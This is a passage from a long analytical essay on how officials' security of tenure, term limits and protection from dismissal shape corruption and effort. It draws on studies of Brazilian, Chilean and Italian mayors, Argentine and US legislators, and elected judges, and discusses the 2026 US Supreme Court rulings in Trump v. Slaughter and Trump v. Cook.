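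Olson reached the opposite conclusion because his bandit gets nothing from a village after losing it. In this model, a group can keep receiving its share after it loses power, so it can still care about the long term even if its time in power is short. Turnover doesn't change the value of the compromise, but it makes groups more afraid of losing it.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved the general result and illustrated it with two levels of turnover. When the ruling group had a 90% chance of keeping power in each period, only an exactly equal division could last without distorting anyone's work. At 60%, a range of divisions could. Both groups would prefer more turnover if they didn't yet know who would rule first. A group already in power may not, particularly if its share is small, because the others must offer more to a group that is hard to remove. But a ruling group with a large share can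 lose from being hard to remove, since its eventual successor will be equally hard to remove and will demand more from it.

Long rule still has one advantage in the model. If the groups are too impatient to sustain the full compromise, the best they can do is tax the work of those out of power. These people then produce less, so the rulers have less to seize and are less tempted to seize it. According to a working-paper version, *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (2009), this distortion shrinks while one group stays in power. This is because, according to the 2006 draft, the group's interests count for more the longer it rules. Once it receives a large share, it has less to gain by seizing the rest, and the others can work more freely.

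This is compatible with the case for turnover. Expecting to keep power makes seizure attractive now, but a group that has already held power for a long time has less left to seize. The gain in efficiency also has a drawback, since it comes partly from the rulers having already secured a larger share of the economy.

After Kimia II, the FDLR was in the situation Olson described. It no longer expected a share of the villages' future output, so it had nothing to lose by plundering them. Turnover would restrain such a group only if it expected a decent life after power and expected to lose that life by abusing power. The Sun City deal provided something like the first condition but not the second, because fighters received posts for having an army, regardless of how they had treated villagers. The model also takes the timing of changes in power as given, so no group in it can improve its position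 by taking up arms. Many people in eastern Congo seem to have responded to the deal by doing exactly that.

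## Mayors and legislators with longer, shorter or final terms

A mayor in a final term will leave office on a known date however well they behave, so voters have nothing left to take away. The FDLR faced a more extreme version of this after Kimia II. Election rules put some officials in this position but not others, sometimes by lottery, so researchers can compare officials who differ in little except how long they can expect to stay in office.

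### Final terms in Brazil and Chile

Brazil has allowed its mayors to run for a second consecutive term since 1997. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each to check how that municipality had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) uses the reports on 496 municipalities to estimate the share of audited money that involved rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated prices. In Itapetinga, for example, calls for bids to supply school lunches went up one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother replied in time.

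On average, second-term mayors misused 7.4% of the money. The share for first-term mayors was 2.0 percentage points, or 27%, lower. The gap grew to 2.7 points when Ferraz and Finan compared mayors in the same state and audit round and adjusted for other differences. In an average municipality, this came to about US$55,000 of federal money.

Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors because they have already won re-election, which may take political skill, and have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan dealt with these differences by changing the comparison group.

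| Second-term mayors compared with | Gap in misused money (percentage points) | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, after adjustments | 2.7 | Measured differences between mayors and towns |
| Newcomers who narrowly beat an incumbent (second-term mayors who narrowly won) | 2.9 to 3.7 | Unmeasured differences between towns |
| First-term mayors likely to win re-election | 3.4 | Political skill |
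| First-term mayors who had been mayor in an earlier decade | 3.9 | Experience |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or, more recently, a local councillor | 2.9 | Experience and current contacts |

The margins of error are wide, roughly two to four points either side, but the gap never shrinks as it should if experience explained it. Second-term mayors who later ran for higher office, and so still had a career to protect, were also 4.9 points less corrupt than those who did not run, although both groups had the same experience. This comparison is weaker because a bad audit may have persuaded some mayors not to run.

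A reform in Chile introduced term limits midway through a term and counted past terms, so a third of mayors suddenly learned that they could not run again. García Cornejo and Hélie (2026), in *Does electoral accountability matter?*, found that the discretionary share of these mayors' purchasing rose by between 9% and 17%. The increase was mostly in consultancy and items for private use, with no rise in health or education. Discretionary purchases are not always corrupt, so this is a less direct measure of theft than the Brazilian audits. But the reform changed the mayors' prospects without changing their character or experience, so the Chilean study is better evidence that losing the chance of re-election changes behaviour.

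After these mayors left office, discretionary purchasing returned to its earlier level but did not fall below it. If the long-serving mayors had built up costly networks of favours, their departure should have brought some improvement, at least eventually.

First-term mayors, who must face the voters, steal less because they can lose the job by stealing and have a fair chance of keeping it if they do not. These results do not show that officials should be insecure, because in the simple model a term limit raises the risk of arbitrary removal to certainty: a mayor in a final term must leave whether or not they steal.

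Ferraz and Finan's results on competition suggest that both conditions matter. Where the mayor's party held only 9% of seats on the local council, second-term mayors misused 8.8 percentage points more of the money than first-term mayors. Where it held 55%, there was no gap. Ferraz and Finan suggest that first-term mayors who are sure of winning can steal as freely as mayors who cannot run again, because their conduct won't affect whether they keep the job. This is only an interpretation, since the gap could have closed because either group behaved differently.

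### Prosecutors and voters

The gap between first- and second-term mayors was 1.4 points in municipalities with a local radio station or newspaper, compared with almost 10 points in those with neither. It was also small in municipalities with a public prosecutor. Prosecutors can go after a mayor in any term, so the loss of electoral incentives should matter less where they are active.

This may explain why the Brazilian result has varied over time. *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to classify all 2,197 lottery audits from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages of reports. GPT-4's estimates of the share of money involved in corruption correlated with human coders' estimates at 0.44 to 0.47, while those of different teams of human coders correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.71. Over the whole period, first-term mayors were still less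 corrupt, but the difference was smaller than Ferraz and Finan found and statistically significant on only one of three measures. The difference was clear in 2003 and 2004, close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015. Two datasets coded by people also put it near zero from 2005 onwards, so there is stronger evidence that it disappeared than that it returned.

Dahis and colleagues tested several explanations. They found no evidence that the mayors first elected in 2000 were unusually honest, or that second-term mayors had become more interested in higher office. Newcomers from the fast-growing Workers' Party were more corrupt than other first-term mayors between 2005 and 2012, but the difference was statistically significant in only one dataset. The legal explanation fits the timing better. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five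 years than those elected in 2000, but the risk fell for those elected in 2012. The 27% figure therefore probably reflects what elections add when courts are weak, and elections may add much less when courts are strong.

The lottery also allowed a direct test of legal deterrence, because it picked some municipalities more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had already been audited with those having their first audit. Auditors found 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. An audit also raised the yearly chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, though from a base of less than 3%. Municipalities with an AM radio station reduced their corruption by 7.5% for each additional neighbour that was audited, presumably because mayors there heard about the audits.

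An audit could reduce corruption through voters or through the courts. To separate the two, Avis and colleagues studied mayors audited twice in the same term, whom voters could not replace between audits. Corruption was 12.7% lower in their municipalities than in those without an earlier audit. Second-term mayors, who were not facing re-election, seemed to respond as much as first-term mayors did, although the estimate of the difference is imprecise.

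Avis and colleagues then fitted a model to 319 audits from the year and a half before the 2012 elections. They estimated from it that 94% of the reduction in corruption came from consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution and a damaged reputation. In these data, first- and second-term mayors were almost equally corrupt, and the corruption an audit uncovered had no detectable link to the mayor's chance of re-election.

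They also used the model to predict the effect of other policies. Raising the chance that voters learn of corruption by five percentage points would reduce it by 9% in first terms and by only 1% in second terms. Raising the non-electoral costs of corruption by 5% would reduce it by about 20% in both. The 20% figure calls for some caution because the model measures corruption on a logarithmic scale, on which a small proportional change means a large change in the number of corrupt acts. The difference between terms is more informative. Voters can do little to restrain second-term mayors, who are leaving anyway, but the risk of conviction still deters them, not least because a conviction bans them from any public office for at least five years.

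In the simulations, giving mayors a raise equal to what the average mayor steals reduced corruption in first terms by only 3%, because voters did so little to hold them to account.

### What an extra term changes in Italy

The comparison of first and second terms in Brazil is mostly about what officials expect to happen next. Long service might do harm in another way, by giving officials and contractors time to learn whom they can trust. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, looked for this effect in 28,058 public works auctions that Italian municipalities held between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a discount on the municipality's maximum price, and the average auction attracted 21 bidders.

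Coviello and Gagliarducci compared places where the incumbent mayor narrowly won another term with places where the incumbent narrowly lost. An extra term reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by 5.7%. It made a local firm 5% more likely to win and increased repeated awards to the same firm by about 26%. The extra cost was small, around €3,400 on an average contract of €540,000.

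Long-serving mayors often have less time left in office, so these effects could have come from being in a final term, as in Brazil. But when Italy introduced a two-term limit in March 1993, it did not count terms already served. Mayors elected shortly before the reform could win two more terms, while those elected shortly after could win only one. As a result, some mayors had served for different lengths of time but could serve the same number of further terms. Coviello and Gagliarducci used this to separate the effects of time served from those of time remaining. A second analysis, based on the date of the reform, gave results similar to those from close elections.

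Public works took longer to finish under long-serving mayors, and standardized goods and services, whose quality varies less, also cost more. Both findings count against the more innocent explanation that experienced mayors choose better contractors and pay more for them. New mayors were more likely to replace the official who ran the auctions. Doing so would give a mayor some control over the auctions and might also break up old relationships with contractors. The evidence suggests collusion but doesn't prove it, because the data contain the results of auctions and not any deals behind them.

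Term limits may also help prevent corruption among permanent staff. Rodriguez (2025), in *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption*, compared Portuguese municipalities whose mayors could not run again in 2013 with similar ones whose mayors could, and linked the limits to a large decrease in such corruption. Letting mayors stay longer can also keep newcomers out of office, even if nobody is corrupt. Italy loosened its limits, allowing a third term in municipalities with fewer than 3,000 people in 2014 and in those with fewer than 5,000 in 2022. According to Kansikas and Bagues (2025), in *Gender Equality Through Turnover*, this left fewer openings for politicians early in their careers and lowered the share of female mayors by 8 percentage points.

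### Longer terms and harder work

Legislators usually have less direct control over money than mayors do, so researchers have mostly studied how hard legislators work. Models of electoral control such as Ferejohn's suggest that shorter terms should make them work harder, because voters can punish them sooner. But in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) found that Argentine legislators worked harder when they had longer terms.

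Argentina elected its whole lower house at once in 1983, when democracy returned, and renewed its whole Senate in 2001. To get back to staggered elections, each chamber drew lots to decide which members would serve shorter first terms. Among 254 deputies, half got two years and half got four. The 71 senators in the study got two, four or six. Dal Bó and Rossi compared how the groups worked in the first two years, before any of their terms ended.

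Longer terms raised an overall index of Argentine legislators' effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized studies. Deputies with two-year terms attended about 51% of committee meetings. Those with four-year terms attended 6 percentage points more and got almost twice as many of their own bills passed.

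Dal Bó and Rossi concluded that legislators treat effort as an investment. A bill may take years to bring its author any credit, so it is worth less to someone who may be gone by then. As this explanation implies, longer terms made more difference to legislators in competitive seats than to those in safe seats, who could already expect to stay. Time spent campaigning is a less likely explanation. The gap in the lower house did not widen in the second year, when the two-year deputies were seeking re-election, and senators with six-year terms outworked those with four-year terms when neither group was campaigning.

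The state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas also assign terms by lot, giving some members two years and others four after district boundaries are redrawn. In *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, Titiunik (2016) found that senators with two-year terms abstained from more votes and introduced fewer bills. They raised and spent more campaign money, but did not seem more responsive to their constituents. Titiunik warned that these lotteries show how a senator responds to a term length when colleagues serve different terms. If every term became longer, senators might also change how they deal with each other.

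A final term should discourage this kind of investment too. In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) studied roughly 6,000 US state legislators, using data on about 780,000 bills and 16 million individual voting records. They found that legislators who could no longer seek re-election sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. The effect was largest among those who never ran for any office again, just as the Brazilian mayors with no further ambitions were the most corrupt.

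Arkansas also limited how many terms senators could serve, so a senator's first draw in the lottery affected when their final term came. In *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, Titiunik and Feher (2018) studied 64 senators, comparing those in their last term with those who had one more election ahead. Here, however, being in the last term had no detectable effect on bills introduced, passed or co-sponsored, on resolutions, or on abstentions.

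Because there were so few senators, Titiunik and Feher could rule out very large reductions on most of these measures, but not small or moderate ones. Arkansas also had unusually safe seats, with an average vote share of 88%, so even senators who could run again had little to fear from voters. The Arkansas result is therefore compatible with Fouirnaies and Hall's, and their much larger sample is better evidence of what happens in most states with term limits.

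More effort from a legislator is not always good for the public. In seven American states studied in *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, legislators brought less state money to their own districts when they could not run again. The whole state pays for this spending while only the district gains, so a legislator who stops pursuing it may benefit everyone else. Attendance and bill counts are also poor measures of the quality of the bills. SIEPR's *State elections, policy choices, and accountability*, a policy brief on Fouirnaies and Hall's work, reports that having to face re-election did not change legislators' ideological positions.

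### Why corruption may be high at both extremes

Campante and colleagues built a model in which insecure officials embezzle and secure ones attract bribes, so it covers both the Brazilian and the Italian kinds of corruption. In the simplest version, an incumbent controls a pool of public resources $K$ and has a chance $\alpha$ of staying in office for the next period. He can steal from the pool or license some of it to a private firm for an upfront bribe. Whatever he leaves, $x$, grows into the next period's pool, $Ax^\gamma$, where $A$ measures productivity and a smaller $\gamma$ means returns diminish faster.

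He leaves resources in the pool until the last unit is worth as much to him there as it would be if he took it now, which happens when $\alpha\gamma A x^{\gamma-1} = 1$. In a steady state $K = Ax^\gamma$, so he leaves a share $\alpha\gamma$ of the pool and takes the rest, $1-\alpha\gamma$, a share that falls as he becomes more secure.

The official earns 1 for each unit he steals. A firm would pay him a bribe of $b$ per unit if it were certain to keep its licence, but only $\alpha b$ if the licence becomes void when he loses office. He therefore steals when $\alpha b$ is below 1 and takes bribes when it is above 1. With $b = 2$, he switches at $\alpha = 0.5$.

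| Chance of surviving $\alpha$ | Share of the pool he takes | Income per unit taken | Corrupt income as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 (theft) | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (either) | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.8 (bribes) | 0.99 |

The last column is U-shaped, unlike the second. Campante and colleagues define corruption as the incumbent's illicit income, and a stable incumbent can earn more while taking less from the pool. High corruption may therefore do less damage in a stable country than in an unstable one. But the model leaves out other harms of bribery, such as contracts that go to incompetent firms.

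Brazil and Mexico illustrate the two sides of the curve. Fernando Collor de Mello became Brazil's president in 1990 with a party that held 6.3% of the seats in the legislature, and many of his appointees could expect only a short time in office. Observers called his administration's corruption unprecedented, and Congress impeached him in 1992. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held power for more than seven decades. Presidents could not run again, but they chose their successors, and by an unwritten rule nobody prosecuted them after they left office. Companies routinely included a commission for the responsible official in the cost of government contracts. The term limit therefore replaced presidents without threatening the network around them.

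To test the model more widely, Campante and colleagues compared countries' average corruption scores for 2002 to 2005 with their leaders' average tenure over the previous 20 years. Corruption was lowest where chief executives stayed about seven to nine years on average. For ruling parties, it was lowest at around 12 to 16 years. This pattern remained after they adjusted for income, democracy, ethnic divisions and other factors, but it weakened when they measured average tenure over ten years instead of 20. Without adjustments, leaders' average tenure explained only 3% of the differences in corruption between countries.

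The corruption scores come from surveys and expert assessments, which measure what people believe. An analyst who knows that a president has ruled for 25 years may assume that corruption is high, and so may one who has just watched three governments collapse. Either assumption would help produce a U-shape even if actual corruption did not vary with stability. Campante and colleagues got broadly similar results from three indices, but one of these is used to calculate another, and analysts with the same prejudices will give similar scores. The indices also combine theft and bribery in a single score, so they cannot confirm that unstable leaders steal more and stable leaders take more bribes.

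Campante and colleagues cite better evidence from a study of Mexican states, which used firms' own reports of unofficial payments. These payments also had a U-shaped relationship with the governor's remaining years in office and support in the legislature. The study covers only one country, but it measures payments more directly and uses time remaining in office, which average tenure captures only roughly.

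### Time ahead and time already served

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies disappears once it is clear what changed for the officials and what the researchers measured.

| Setting | What changed for officials | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final terms in Brazil and Chile | Removal became certain, so voters could no longer punish misconduct | Fraud and discretionary purchasing | Worse, though not in Brazil from 2005 to 2012 |
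| Earlier audits in Brazil | Misconduct seemed more likely to bring legal penalties, in any term | Corrupt acts | Better |
| An extra term in Italy | Officials had served longer but had similar prospects | Signs of collusion | Worse |
| Longer terms in Argentina and US state senates | Both arbitrary and conduct-linked removal came later | Legislative work | More work |
| Longer average tenure across countries | Several kinds of security at once | Perceived corruption | Better at first, then worse |

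Officials who expect to stay in office have a reason to invest and something to lose. As they stay, they also build useful connections, including corrupt ones. A constitution can't give officials the incentives that come with expecting a long tenure without eventually producing officials who have served long enough to build those connections.

The available estimates suggest that, at least for mayors, final terms cost more than long tenure. In Brazil's early audits, the final-term problem cost 2.7% of federal money, while an extra term in Italy added about 0.6% to the price of public works. The comparison is rough because the two countries have very different levels of corruption, and the Italian figure leaves out delays and covers only one more term. Evidence from Chile is consistent with this, since removing the prospect of re-election did damage quickly and replacing the mayors only undid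 that damage.

Campante and colleagues recommend combining re-election with an eventual term limit. Voters would still have little hold over an official in the final term, but judging by the Brazilian audits, penalties that do not depend on elections could fill that gap. The prospect of a later career may also help, if a bad record would spoil it. Collusion might need a different remedy, such as regularly rotating procurement staff, which would disrupt their relationships with contractors without shortening the mayor's time horizon.

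None of these natural experiments changed how much losing office would hurt an official who had behaved well. The mayors and legislators in them could generally expect to go home safely when their terms ended, so they had much less reason to fight removal than a ruler who expects prison or death.

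## Judges and central bankers protected from dismissal

Voters had little control over the Brazilian mayors in their final terms, and many constitutions deliberately shield judges and central bankers from voters. Alexander Hamilton gave a reason for secure tenure in *Federalist 71* (1788), one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify their new constitution. He argued that the more securely people hold something, the more they care about it and the more they will risk for it. An official who may soon lose office has little reason to face public anger by resisting a popular mistake.

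Hamilton defended a four-year term for the president, but he expected a president's firmness to decline as the next election approached. In *Federalist 78* he went further for judges, arguing that they should keep their posts for as long as they behaved well.

Hamilton wanted officials to have a long time horizon so that they would stand up to the people they served, whereas Olson's bandit needed one to make sparing the villagers worthwhile. But officials with a valuable office also have more to lose by defying anyone who can dismiss them, so a long term makes them braver only if their decisions do not put it at risk.

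### When the popular decision is the safe one

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole worked out when protection from voters leads to better decisions. In their model, someone has to make two decisions, one after the other. Each time, the more popular option is right with probability $p$, which is at least a half. Officials, unlike voters, know which option is right. With probability $\pi$ an official wants what is best for the public, and otherwise she wants the opposite.

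The public can decide by referendum, which always produces the popular choice. It can leave both decisions to a "judge", who keeps her post whatever she does. Or it can appoint a "politician", who faces an election between the two decisions. Voters do not yet know whether her first decision was right, so they re-elect her only if it was popular.

Suppose a politician values making the decision she prefers at 1 and holding office at a further $R$, and weights future benefits at 0.9 of present ones. If she chooses the popular option against her own judgement, she gives up 1 now for future benefits worth $0.9(1+R)$ to her today. She does better to pander if $R$ is more than about 0.11, which is only a slight attachment to office. Every politician with that much attachment then makes the popular choice, so voters learn nothing about which of them to keep.

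The table shows how many of the two decisions will be right on average.

| Who decides | Hard question, good officials ($p=0.6$, $\pi=0.8$) | Easy question, good officials ($p=0.9$, $\pi=0.8$) | Hard question, poor officials ($p=0.6$, $\pi=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| A judge | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| A politician who panders | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
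| A politician who does not pander | 1.63 | 1.73 | 1.05 |

Protecting officials works better than electing them when the question is hard, the officials are well chosen, and elections would make them pander. If the public has a good idea of the answer, it should decide for itself. If officials are no more than 50% likely to share the public's aims, protecting them is the worst of the four arrangements. A politician who follows her own judgement always does better than a judge, because voters can re-elect or replace her based on her first decision.

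Politicians are less likely to pander on major decisions, such as whether to go to war, because they care more about getting those right. They are also less likely to pander if voters will find out before the election whether the decision was right. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials who value office highly always choose correctly if voters are likely enough to find out in time. So wanting to stay in office can make officials behave well or badly, depending on what voters know. The case for protecting officials from dismissal is strongest where results are slow to appear or hard to judge, as with interest rates and prison sentences.

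Protected officials also have more reason to study a question. With $p=0.6$, a judge will spend effort worth up to 0.4 to find out which option is right, since otherwise she would be wrong 40% of the time. A politician who shares the public's aims and values office only as a chance to make the next decision will spend effort worth only up to 0.04, because she would lose that chance if she learned that the unpopular option was right and acted on it. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges should make highly technical decisions.

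### Judges who face elections

Most American states elect at least some of their judges, so researchers can check whether judges' firmness declines before an election, as Hamilton expected. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), the political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 criminal sentences from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote on whether to keep them. Their sentences became harsher as this vote approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case. They suggested that voters know little about most cases but are more likely to hear of an overly light sentence than an overly heavy one.

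In *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013), Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a similar pattern in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Judges there may depart from sentencing guidelines, and sentences above the recommended range became 50% more common over the cycle. These departures accounted for much of the increase in sentence length, so tighter limits on discretion would leave elected judges less room to pander. Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker looked at more states in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (2019) and found the pattern in some but not in others.

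These studies do not show which sentences were right, since voters may want longer ones and judges may be too lenient when no election is near. But no theory of punishment can justify giving two people different sentences for the same crime because one came to court closer to an election.

Evidence from other kinds of case is more mixed. Maskin and Tirole cite a 2003 study by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that workers filed more discrimination charges in states where judges had to seek re-election. Besley and Payne attributed this to the judges' incentives, not to differences in who became a judge. Among states where politicians appointed judges, those that gave judges life terms had the fewest charges. Households also paid less for electricity in states that elected their regulators, which may mean that elections protect consumers, or that elected regulators hold prices down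 to please voters and so reduce future investment. Some studies that Maskin and Tirole cite suggest that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones, which could happen if appointed judges need the governor's favour to keep their posts.

### Rewarding the wrong decision

Pandering is one of several ways accountability can backfire. Even a perfectly rational public may reward bad decisions if it is unsure both what its officials are like and what their decisions will achieve, which Gersen and Stephenson (2014) call an information problem in *Over-Accountability*. Officials then do what the public expects a good official to do, even when they know something else would be better.

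One of their examples is a US transport secretary who has to decide whether all new cars must have rear-view cameras. Suppose the president cannot check the figures and suspects that some secretaries do favours for carmakers. An honest secretary who finds that the cameras cost more than they are worth may still require them, just to protect her reputation, because a corrupt secretary would also reject them. Watching her more closely would not help unless the president also learned more about the cameras.

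Other officials take bold risks to look talented, or stick to a failing policy because changing course would mean admitting a mistake. They may also treat an unpopular group more harshly than the public would want if it knew the facts, or favour a sympathetic group too much.

Gersen and Stephenson describe two kinds of remedy. One is to reduce accountability for certain decisions, for example by giving them to a court, lengthening terms or making the decisions less visible. The other is to leave those decisions with an accountable official and add an overseer, although they warn that oversight sometimes makes the distortion worse. For example, an overseer who depends on the same ill-informed public may feel the same pressure to do what looks good.

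### Auditors who don't owe their posts to politicians

Protected officials can also help hold others to account. In Brazil, each state has an audit court that examines how officials spend public money and can punish those who break the law. The state's governor or legislature chooses most of its members, but career auditors who entered through competitive examinations also decide cases. The courts assign cases by lottery, so each kind of auditor judges a similar mix of politicians.

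*Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (2016), by Daniel Hidalgo, Júlio Canello and Renato Lima-de-Oliveira, used this lottery to compare politically appointed auditors with career auditors. Auditors chosen freely by politicians punished lawbreaking politicians less often than career auditors did, especially when the politician was on their own side. Even auditors whom the governor had to choose from a list of qualified professionals were more lenient than career auditors.

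A higher rate of punishment is not always better, and career auditors differ from political appointees in training as well as independence. But the gap between the two groups is larger for politicians of the auditor's own party, which suggests favouritism. If career auditors were simply stricter, they should have been stricter with everyone.

The Brazilian constitution protects both kinds of auditor from dismissal, so the bias did not come from fear of losing the job. The auditors politicians chose may have felt grateful to them, or politicians may have chosen people who already sympathized with them. Secure tenure therefore doesn't make officials impartial if the people they scrutinize can choose them. This is the problem in the last column of the table, where protection preserves whatever bias officials bring to the job.

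### Two American rulings on dismissal

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether a president may dismiss officials whom Congress has tried to protect. The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

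A federal district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the protection from dismissal violated the constitutional separation of powers, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. According to *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026), the reasoning also applies to other bodies, including those for labour relations and product safety.

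The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Cook over allegations that she had claimed two homes as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the bank. She denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her with a crime. Within weeks a federal district court blocked the dismissal while her lawsuit continued, and an appeals court declined to suspend that order.

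In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court also left the order in place, by five votes to four. The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. It rejected Cook's argument that only conduct in office could count. The decision rested on the narrower ground that Trump had given Cook neither notice of the charges nor a chance to answer them before dismissing her, though the law entitled her to both. The justices did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause.

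Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions, and in *Cook* he distinguished arbitrary removal from removal linked to conduct. He wrote that if a president could treat any misstep, past or present, as cause, governors would know it and it would affect how they voted. A rule against bad conduct would then not protect governors who behaved well, because a president who disliked their votes could find something else to accuse them of. Cook says this happened to her and that the real reason was her refusal to bow to pressure over interest rates. Trump wants much lower rates, partly so the government can borrow more cheaply. If he replaced Cook, his appointees could form a majority on the bank's seven-member board.

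Central banks need this protection because politicians are tempted to ask for too much cheap credit, which brings jobs and spending soon but may cause inflation later. If businesses and lenders expect the central bank to give way, they raise prices and interest rates in advance. The Supreme Court therefore thought that appearing independent mattered as well as being independent. It quoted Hamilton, who warned that mere suspicion of political control would damage a national bank's credit.

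### The democratic objection

The best argument against protecting officials is in the *Slaughter* ruling, and it also draws on Hamilton. He wanted a single president in charge of the executive because sharing power among several people makes it hard to know whom to blame. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, makes rules with the force of law and collects billions of dollars in civil penalties. If its commissioners do this badly and the president cannot dismiss them, voters have nobody to punish. In the first Congress, James Madison described the alternative as a "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president on the community. The Supreme Court added that officials who escape the president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

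This objection applies to Maskin and Tirole's argument as well. The behavior they call pandering can also be seen as doing what the public wants. An unelected official who overrides the public may know more than they do, or may just have different values. If her values are different, people who cannot remove her have little protection.

But voters judge a president on hundreds of decisions at once, so the chain conveys little of what they think about any one decision. It is weakest in a president's second term, when the Constitution bars the president from being elected again. Officials whom a president can dismiss at will also have good reason to avoid investigating that president's allies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression", as Sherman reports.

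Mexico tried to make judges more accountable by letting voters choose them. Under a 2024 constitutional reform, it elected its whole Supreme Court, about half of its other federal judges and many state judges on 1 June 2025. The reform arbitrarily removed sitting judges by ending their terms early, although they could stand for election.

Only about 13% of eligible voters took part. People in many places received leaflets telling them which candidates to choose, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on such leaflets. In August 2025 the federal electoral tribunal voted three to two against annulling the Supreme Court election over the leaflets.

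Most voters probably knew little about the candidates, because some ballots listed dozens of unfamiliar names. In these conditions, whoever can organize a small number of voters may gain more control over the courts than the public does. The low turnout and the leaflets are evidence about how judges got their posts, but they don't show whether the judges' rulings are worse. Still, if candidates need a party's help to win, and judges need it again to be re-elected, they have reason to avoid offending that party. The old system also had a serious weakness, since judges were hard to remove and many Mexicans saw the courts as corrupt and remote.

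### Limits on officials who are hard to remove

If voters cannot easily remove an official, they can still limit what she decides. Maskin and Tirole show why protected officials should have less discretion than elected ones. With good officials and a hard question, as in the first column of the table, a judge's own decision will be right 80% of the time. Letting her depart from an existing rule makes sense only if the rule is right less than 80% of the time. For a politician who doesn't pander, the threshold is slightly higher, at about 82%, because her decisions also help voters choose whom to keep.

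Real institutions follow this pattern to some extent. The US Supreme Court can decide only the cases that people bring to it, while Congress sets its own agenda. By law, the Federal Reserve must pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. These goals can conflict, so its governors have plenty of discretion. But no reading of those goals would allow a governor to use interest rates to help a favoured candidate.

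Published reasons make it easier to tell when an official has gone beyond such limits. Publishing them is a form of procedural accountability, which reduced self-serving choices in the experiments on investors. It can be compatible with Gersen and Stephenson's suggestion that some decisions should be less visible, because the people who evaluate the reasons need not be the ones who would misjudge the decision. An appeal court can read a judge's explanation of an unpopular sentence and assess it by legal standards, whereas voters may hear only that the sentence was short. The court can also correct the sentence while leaving the judge in her post, so she has less reason to fear being wrong.

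Sharing power among several protected officials limits the damage any one of them can do. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered terms, so one seat normally comes up every two years. They set interest rates together with representatives of regional banks. Maskin and Tirole note that a risk-averse public will not want to depend on a single official for too long, although frequent replacement has its own drawbacks.

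The public can also remove the protection by changing the law. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, which the government did not control, and voters then re-elected him. The veto may have been a mistake, since the Supreme Court attributes later financial panics partly to his campaign against the bank, but he had the power to make that choice. A protected central bank is not a form of lock-in, because Congress could still let presidents dismiss Federal Reserve governors at will, though a president who wants that power has to win it openly from Congress.

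Removal for cause deals with misconduct that the other limits miss, but how well it works depends on who judges the charge. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts noted that Trump could try again to dismiss Cook if he gave her proper notice and a hearing. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in October that he had set up a committee to question her. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss her.

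The administration has scheduled Cook's hearing for 14 December 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made and said Cook would not attend. The committee has said it may draw adverse conclusions from her absence.

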